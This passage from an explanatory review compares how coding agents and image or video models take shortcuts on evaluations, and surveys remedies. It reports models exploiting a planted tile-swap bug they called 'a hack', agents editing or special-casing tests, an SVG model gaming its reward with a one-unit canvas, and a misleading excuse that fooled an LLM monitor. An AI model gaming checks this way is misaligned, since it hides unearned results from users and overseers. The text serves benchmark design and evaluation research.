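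Many shortcuts in code leave the problem unchanged. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, checked successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro for deliberate exploitation. The main method was looking up the official fix in the project's version history.

| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% of 49 |
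| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% of 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% of 96 |

The rates have fallen a lot recently, but Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to version histories and the network, so they treat the rates as descriptive.

### A sliding puzzle with a planted bug

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted the shortcuts themselves so that a program could record whether a model used one. They gave language models text games and a mock file system. In five of the games, the files included source code with a deliberate bug.

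One of these games is the 15-puzzle, a 4×4 sliding puzzle. The bug lets any two neighbouring tiles swap places, not just a tile and the gap. One such swap would fix the unsolvable eight-tile board described earlier.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the game accepted swaps and wrote, "This is a hack that lets me rearrange tiles freely." It then compared the board with the goal row by row. In another run, its first move swapped the 6 and the 5. That swap could have been a mistake, but the model then wrote in its reasoning that the game had accepted it and deliberately planned more swaps to finish within the eight turns left.

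Twelve models each played the five games, usually in five runs per game of three rounds each. On average, a model used the bug at least once in 34.8 per cent of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate (8 per cent) and Qwen3.6 Plus the highest (50 per cent). Sonnet 4.6 used it in 9 of 25 runs (36 per cent), so its true rate could plausibly be between 20 and 55 per cent. These figures pool the 15-puzzle with Sudoku, Wordle, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi, so they aren't rates for sliding puzzles.

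In further tests with five models, shortcuts generally became more common as the games got harder, as one would expect if models turn to shortcuts when the legitimate route looks unpromising. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because every ImpossibleBench task is impossible, however easy the original was, and a simpler program makes a shortcut easier to work out.

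### Five points of comparison

| | Coding agent edits a test | Image model redraws a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change a separate action? | Yes, an edit to a file | No, the maze and the route come out together |
| Can a written trace show awareness? | Yes, if the agent writes one | Not from the image generator |
| Can the evaluator lock the original? | Yes, by making the tests read-only | Only the stored copy, not the maze in the output |
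| Is a change exact? | Yes, two files match or they don't | No, the comparison needs a tolerance |
| Would a person notice? | Yes, on reading the list of edits | Usually only by comparing the two pictures |

The contrast is weaker than it appears in the table. Like redrawing, special-casing happens inside the answer, so comparing the test files before and after would not reveal it.

A written trace can also mislead. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to replace an outdated option name in a program with a new one, but the planted test required the old name. The model wrote code to pass the test and justified this as backward compatibility. A monitor, a second language model that reads the record for signs of cheating, accepted the excuse. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on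 LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

Making tests read-only stops a model from editing them but not from writing code that special-cases them. Zhong and colleagues found read-only tests particularly effective with Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, though it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks.

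An exact comparison of two files shows whether a test's text changed, but not whether the test got worse, since editing is the right repair when a test is out of date. Liang and colleagues therefore ran each edited test on the broken program to see whether it still caught the fault. This serves the same purpose as checking a maze route against the original walls.

A user who sees only "all tests passed" is no better able to notice a shortcut than one who glances at a solved maze. Even people who read the whole record can disagree about how to classify a run. Two researchers on Luo and colleagues' team labeled 39 successful runs as legitimate, unearned or deliberately exploited, and they chose different labels for eight.

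GPT-5's 76 per cent on ImpossibleBench cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's rate of redrawn mazes, because the two measure different things. ImpossibleBench's tasks have no valid solution, so the right response is to stop, whereas most of the mazes and Sudokus given to image models can be solved.

Coding agents also respond strongly to what they are told and allowed to do. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving it the option to end the run and ask for a person lowered the rate from 54 to 9 per cent. If the model were merely miscopying the tests, these changes should not have had such large effects. The image-model tests described earlier show no comparable sign of choice.

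### Mazes copied into text

A model can also change the problem in its working notes without altering the picture. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) studied this with MazeBench, a set of 110 maze pictures. The models had to reply with a list of moves (up, down, left or right), and a program compared the list with the shortest routes through the real maze. GPT-5.4 solved 91 per cent of the 100 core mazes and GPT-5.5 solved 96 per cent. With reasoning turned off, they solved 12 and 15 per cent.

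The Claude models' visible working shows that they wrote the maze out as rows of walls and openings, then tried one path after another through the text. (The "BFS" in the title is breadth-first search, a standard method of exploring a maze outwards from the start.) Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models work this way. For GPT-5.4, the published evidence is mostly indirect, such as the gain from more reasoning, so the 91 per cent doesn't by itself show that it searched a text grid.

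If the model's text copy of a maze differs from the picture, the model searches a different maze. Claude Opus 4.6 read an 8×8 maze as 10×10, a 9×9 maze as 11×11 and an empty 5×5 grid as 7×7. Each copy is two cells too wide and two cells too tall, as if the model had added a frame. A solid frame would be harmless, but the top row of the 10×10 copy has openings. The 9×9 maze has no route to the goal, but the model reported a 14-step route through cells that are walls in the picture.

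Such errors add up quickly. If a model copied each cell correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a whole n×n maze right with probability

0.99^(n²)

which is about 53 per cent for an 8×8 maze and 2 per cent for a 20×20 one. Not every error would affect the route, but a single missing wall can be enough.

To measure how much copying mattered, Rodríguez Salgado gave two models the correct maze grid as text. At the same reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31 per cent with pictures and 90 per cent with text, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 2 per cent and 80 per cent. Most of their failures with pictures therefore came from reading the maze rather than searching it.

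The resulting wrong answers are easy to catch because the original maze is intact and the moves are exact. The substitute maze exists only in the model's notes, so a redrawn wall can't make a wrong route appear correct. The crops discussed earlier also leave the original intact, but unlike the substitute mazes in MazeBench, they can't contain walls that were missing from the original.

### When code has to match a picture

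Some models write code that draws a picture, and an evaluator compares the result with a reference image. A shortcut in the code can change the reference image, or at least the version the evaluator uses. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) documents a clear case in a model that turns pictures into SVG, a format that describes shapes in code. Training rewarded drawings that resembled the reference.

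The training program took the size of the drawing from the model's code and resized the reference to match. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit. Both pictures lost nearly all their detail, and the reward rose. If each shrank to a single pixel, a detailed drawing and a plain square of the right colour would look identical. The researchers fixed this by always drawing at the reference's original size. Locking the reference file would not have helped, because only the evaluator's working copy changed.

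A loose comparison can also give undue credit without any tampering. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) show a reproduced chart that scored above 0.99 on a common image-similarity measure despite errors in its bubble positions, vertical axis and colour bar. They argue that training on such measures leads to reward hacking. That may be true for tables, where results got worse, but on charts such training raised one model's average score from 69.6 to 76.1. Training with their own judge raised it to 78.0.

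Agents that build web pages from screenshots have a more obvious shortcut. They could place the screenshot on the page as one large image, which would match perfectly without reproducing any of the page's structure. *Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) forbids the agent to crop or screenshot the reference in its instructions for rebuilding a page. Somebody evidently foresaw the shortcut, but the ban doesn't show that an agent took it.

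Overwriting the reference image would be even closer to editing a test. Vitest's *Visual Regression Testing*, a guide to checking web pages against stored screenshots, gives a single command that replaces the references after an intended change. It advises people to review the new screenshots before saving them to the project. An agent could run the same command to make a broken page pass, but the guide doesn't document such a case.

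### Does "cheating" suit both?

In ordinary use, cheating means knowingly breaking a rule to gain an advantage. Luo and colleagues define a violation similarly, requiring evidence of a way around the task, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a connection to the grade. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect a real solution but lacks this evidence.

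Sonnet 4.6's tile swaps fit the ordinary word well, since the model called them a hack and planned to use them. Roth and colleagues point out that models that used a shortcut once nearly always used it again in later rounds. This is weaker evidence of intent, because the earlier rounds stayed in the model's context and it may have just continued the pattern. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model can open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

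Even in code, "cheating" covers quite different behaviour. In one ImpossibleBench task, the planted test wrongly required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected the test by reversing the requirement and explained why in a comment. It disobeyed an instruction not to modify the tests, but did so openly. The benchmark counts this as cheating, and also counts GPT-5's use of an error code that was equal to everything.

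The evidence doesn't support saying that image models "cheat," because nobody has shown that they knowingly choose to change a maze. When a benchmark accepts a route through a redrawn maze, "unearned pass" is more accurate. Miscopying a maze in MazeBench doesn't lead to an unearned pass, because the program rejects the wrong route.

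## What makes models leave the original alone?

The only sure way to keep the original unchanged is to stop the model from drawing it. A program can draw the model's answer on the stored original, or paste the original back over everything the task doesn't allow the model to change. Checking several outputs and keeping one that passes is only as reliable as the check, and sometimes no output will pass. Training and prompting only make alterations less likely.

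### Drawing the answer on the original

For a maze, the model can return a list of moves, and a program then draws the route on its own copy of the picture. For the raccoon scene, the model can return the centre and radius of a circle. The program adds only the line or the circle, so the rest of the picture stays as the user supplied it. Wrong answers are then easy to see, because the line runs into a wall or there is no raccoon inside the circle.

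The drawback is that some models are much worse at giving positions than at painting a result. In *Thinking in Frames*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on tangrams, in which seven pieces must fill an outline. Qwen3-VL-8B returned coordinates for a separate program to draw, Qwen-Image-Edit painted the finished picture, and Wan 2.2 generated a video. The table shows how often each model put all seven pieces in place without distorting them, for outlines that were not in the training data.

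| Version | Coordinates | Edited picture | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces only need sliding | 1.6% | 76.0% | 60.8% |
| Pieces also need turning | 1.6% | 43.2% | 22.4% |

In the easier version, Qwen3-VL-8B placed 58.9 per cent of the pieces correctly, or about four out of seven. The drawing program kept the pieces' shapes intact, but a tangram is wrong if even one piece is misplaced.

On other problems, answering in text is more accurate as well as safer. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sketches of a ball that rolls down ramps into one of three buckets. One of Google's image models chose the right bucket 58 per cent of the time when it answered with a word and 37 per cent when it drew the ball in place. (The paper calls this model Nano Banana 2 but gives the version number of the original Nano Banana.) Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96 per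 cent in text, and GPT-5.5 did equally well on MazeBench by listing moves. Strong models therefore lose little accuracy by answering problems like these in text. The tangram result comes from a small model and may not apply to stronger ones.

A model can keep the picture intact and still not answer the problem in it. Geirhos and colleagues turned the buckets upside down, so that the ball couldn't fall into any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "none" in only 4 per cent of cases. In 87 per cent, it named the bucket that would have been right before the change, although it always answered correctly when asked whether the buckets were upside down. It had answered a more familiar problem, but anyone looking at the picture could see the mistake.

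### Pasting the original back

When a program pastes the original maze back, it keeps the model's pixels only in the corridors, not in the start and target squares. In the small example below, ■ is a wall, · is an open square and o is the model's line from S to T.

| Row | Original | Model's output | After pasting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S · ■ · T | S o o o T | S o ■ o T |
| 2 | · ■ ■ ■ · | · ■ ■ ■ · | · ■ ■ ■ · |
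| 3 | · · · · · | · · · · · | · · · · · |

The model removed a wall and drew a straight line through the gap. When the program restores the wall, it blocks the line, and the solution is visibly wrong. The correct route goes down the left side, along the bottom and up the right side, through seven squares that are still empty.

The same reasoning holds for any maze. Let Q be the squares covered by the model's line and C the open squares of the original. After pasting, the visible line is

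Q ∩ C

which is never larger than Q. Pasting can delete parts of the line but can't add any. If the remaining line connects the start to the target, it lies entirely in the original's corridors, and the model had already drawn a correct route. So pasting can repair a picture in which the model redrew an irrelevant corner, but it can't solve a maze that the model failed to solve.

As with checking, the program has to align the two pictures first, and someone has to define in advance the region that may change. Wu and colleagues mark such regions to train their editing models, and they enlarge them because a new object may have a different shape from the one it replaces. This leaves less of the original protected.

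In the raccoon scene, the ring could go anywhere, so the program would have to copy only the ring's red pixels onto the original. Pasting doesn't suit jigsaws, tangrams or matchstick puzzles, because the given parts have to move. For those, it is better to have a program move the stored pieces to the coordinates the model returns.

### Keeping an output that passes

If the model has to draw the whole picture, the user can ask for several outputs and keep one that passes a check against the original. VIPER gives an idea of how much this might help, because Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one video reached the goal without breaking a constraint.

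| Model | 1 try | 4 tries | 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 20.3% | 34.3% | 43.2% |
| Sora 2 | 23.3% | 46.1% | 58.6% |

The last column shows the chance that at least one of the eight videos is good. A random pick from Veo 3.1's eight videos would still have only about a 20 per cent chance of being good.

If every problem had the same 20.3 per cent chance on each try, eight independent tries would succeed on

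1 − (1 − 0.203)⁸ ≈ 84%

of them. The actual figure is about half that, so Veo 3.1's successes must be concentrated in certain problems. On many of the others it probably fails almost every time, and extra tries are of little use.

The check also has to be very reliable. If it wrongly passes one bad video in ten, and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of eight bad videos with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. All eight of Veo 3.1's videos were bad on 56.8 per cent of the problems, so the user would receive a false solution on at least 32 per cent of all problems. VIPER's judge sampled only one frame per second, so even the videos it passed may contain brief alterations.

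When there are few possible answers, a model that gets many tries can score highly by guessing. Nano Banana Pro got at least one of ten answers right on 99 per cent of the ball problems. Random guessing among three buckets would do so on 98.3 per cent (1 − (2/3)¹⁰).

Taking the most common answer from 20 videos per problem raised Veo 3.1's accuracy on the ball sketches from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent. This method needs no check, but it compares only the answers, so it can select a video in which a ramp moved.

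For mazes and Sudokus, a deterministic check can select the correct output. Anyone who can write that check can usually also write a program that solves the puzzle, so selection is more valuable for problems that no ordinary program can solve. Selection is also expensive. Geirhos and colleagues put the price of an eight-second Veo 3.1 video at $3.20, so eight tries cost $25.60 whether or not any succeed.

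### Training on unchanged mazes

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Wan 2.2 on VR-Bench, their collection of mazes and related puzzles. The training videos show a marker following the shortest route through a maze that stays still, so they demonstrate both what to do and what to leave alone. The table compares the model before and after training. Maze Fidelity is the average percentage of the background that matches the video's first frame.

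| Puzzle | Maze Fidelity | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 85.5 → 91.2 | 6.9% → 76.4% |
| Maze with curved paths | 97.4 → 98.1 | 12.5% → 69.4% |
| Field of traps | 83.7 → 93.3 | 0% → 100% |
| 3D maze | 94.7 → 95.7 | 31.9% → 100% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 93.5 → 94.1 | 11.1% → 69.4% |

The mazes were better preserved after training, but the improvement was far smaller than the gain in reaching the goal. In regular mazes, the share of the background that changed fell from 14.5 to 8.8 per cent. In three of the puzzles, fidelity was already high and rose by a point or less.

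Sora 2 scored 96.5 for Maze Fidelity on regular mazes without this training, even though the walls it drew in MMGR had little in common with the originals. The training may therefore have done more to keep the maze stable than to make it match the supplied picture.

The model's success also depended on how the puzzles looked. Wan and colleagues trained it on one visual style of each puzzle. On fields of traps in two other styles, it reached the goal in 38.9 per cent of videos for one style and 1.4 per cent for the other. This kind of training requires both access to the model's weights and correct solution videos, which are easy to produce for mazes but not for most other tasks.

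### Rewarding preservation

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score outputs, not finished solutions. Wu and colleagues' CoCoEdit method slightly improved preservation in FLUX.1 Kontext and had a larger effect on Qwen-Image-Edit. There, similarity outside the edited region rose from 19.5 to 22.3 decibels, almost halving the squared error. The edits' judged quality also rose, from 7.56 to 7.75 out of 10. Edit-R1, which doesn't reward preservation, reduced similarity to 18.4 decibels.

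Even at 22.3 decibels, pixels outside the edit typically differ from the original by about 20 brightness levels out of 255.

Training ran for 1,000 iterations on eight A800 processors, while a second machine ran the judge model. If each iteration took the reported 12 minutes, training took about 200 hours. Edit-R1 takes about 10 minutes per iteration, so rewarding preservation adds roughly a fifth to the training time.

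Other recent methods differ mainly in how they detect unwanted changes. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for keeping the area outside the edit similar in pixels, structure and appearance. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* has a vision-language model list the requested changes that are missing and the changes nobody requested. *PreserveReward* trains a judge to score preservation, using a teacher model that compares object counts and layout across the whole picture. Comparing the layout could help catch narrow gaps in maze walls.

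A reward for similarity can also teach a model to leave the picture unchanged. When Wu and colleagues gave similarity and edit quality equal weight, their model eventually returned pictures with no visible edit. Zhao and colleagues also tried equal weights at first in *Trust Your Critic*. The overall score on an editing benchmark fell from 7.54 to 1.06, while the picture quality score rose from 7.86 to 8.71, since an untouched photograph usually looks fine. Shifting the weights to 60:40 in favour of the edit raised the overall score only to 6.51. The multiplied reward described earlier raised it to 7.84.

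A model with this habit would return a maze unsolved. That is a failure too, but the user can see it at once.

These two teams trained on ordinary picture edits, so their results don't show whether such a reward would stop a model from changing a thin wall or a Sudoku clue. Including preservation in the reward also doesn't guarantee it, since the virtual try-on model sometimes replaced the background.

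### Does it help to ask?

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction such as "keep everything else unchanged". In VIPER, Li and colleagues came closest to measuring its effect when they added each problem's constraints to Veo 3.1's prompt.

| Tasks | Usual prompt | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, chess, tic-tac-toe and Sudoku | 20.0% | 31.3% |
| Dice, cubes and picture puzzles | 10.7% | 14.7% |
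| Physics | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Moving shapes and zooming | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Written problems | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Navigation and handling objects | 41.0% | 37.6% |
| Overall | 20.3% | 22.7% |

The overall gain is about seven of 309 videos and could be chance. The gain on mazes and board puzzles is more promising, but it is only about nine extra successes on roughly 80 problems.

These scores also require the video to reach the goal, so they don't show whether Veo 3.1 changed less of the picture or just made better moves. Some of the usual prompts already included an instruction to preserve parts of the picture. The tic-tac-toe prompt specified that the grid lines and existing marks "remain undisturbed". Nobody seems to have published a test of the instruction alone, which would require running a model on the same pictures with and without it, then comparing the given elements with the originals.

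### Changing the picture instead of the words

Geirhos and colleagues found that video models often do better when the problem looks like a real scene. In their method, a person or a language model proposes a new look, and an image editor redraws the original picture several times. Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the most faithful version, and the video model starts from that. For the ball problems, they turned the circle into a red billiard ball and the lines into wooden shelves of the same length and position. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 59.3 per cent for Veo 3.1 and from 56.3 to 67.5 per cent for Omni Flash, another Google video model.

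The realistic look probably caused the gain. The new prompt also said that everything except the ball stays unchanged, but that instruction alone may have had little effect. When Geirhos and colleagues used the same prompt with deliberately unnatural textures, most models did only about as well as on the sketches.

They then had Gemini propose 20 looks for each of several sets of problems. These covered the ball problems, mazes, connecting dots, sorting numbers, finding target objects and RushHour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a car park. On number sorting, the best new look raised Veo 3.1's success rate from 4 to 76 per cent, and the best rewording of the instruction raised it to 86 per cent.

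Reporting only the best of 20 looks exaggerates the benefit. On a set of ten ball problems, the best look scored 73 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the original. Each figure comes from 100 videos, so even if the look made no difference, the best of 20 would score about 66 per cent on average by chance.

Most of these scores measure success at the task. For sorting, searching and connecting dots, the researchers told the judge to be lenient about warping and flickering. They tested preservation directly in a simpler scene, where a red and a blue object move along two paths until they meet. Human reviewers passed a video only if nothing appeared, vanished or changed shape. None of Veo 3.1's 100 videos passed when the objects were circles on dashed lines, but 59 per cent passed when they were rail wagons on tracks. This is the best evidence that the supplied picture affects how well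 a model preserves it.

In RushHour, videos often broke explicit instructions. The prompt allowed the cars to move only forwards or backwards and forbade adding, removing or reshaping anything. A strict program tracked each car and rejected a video if a car left its line or changed too much. On 120 videos, the program's agreement with people had a kappa of 0, which implies that it accepted none, while people accepted about 28. In most videos, the first car to move had strayed from its line before another car moved. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used a looser program that ignores each car after its initial move. They measured their RushHour gains with that program, so the gains don't show that the cars stayed on their lines.

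Redrawing the picture costs about $0.40, an eighth of the price of a video, but it doesn't reliably help image generators. The model that scored 37 per cent when it drew its answers on the ball sketches scored only 21 per cent on the realistic versions. The method also relies on an image model to copy the layout, and that step can alter the problem. Geirhos and colleagues checked their realistic ball problems themselves to make sure the redrawing hadn't made them easier. Anyone using the method would have to compare the new picture with the original, then test the video's answer on the original.
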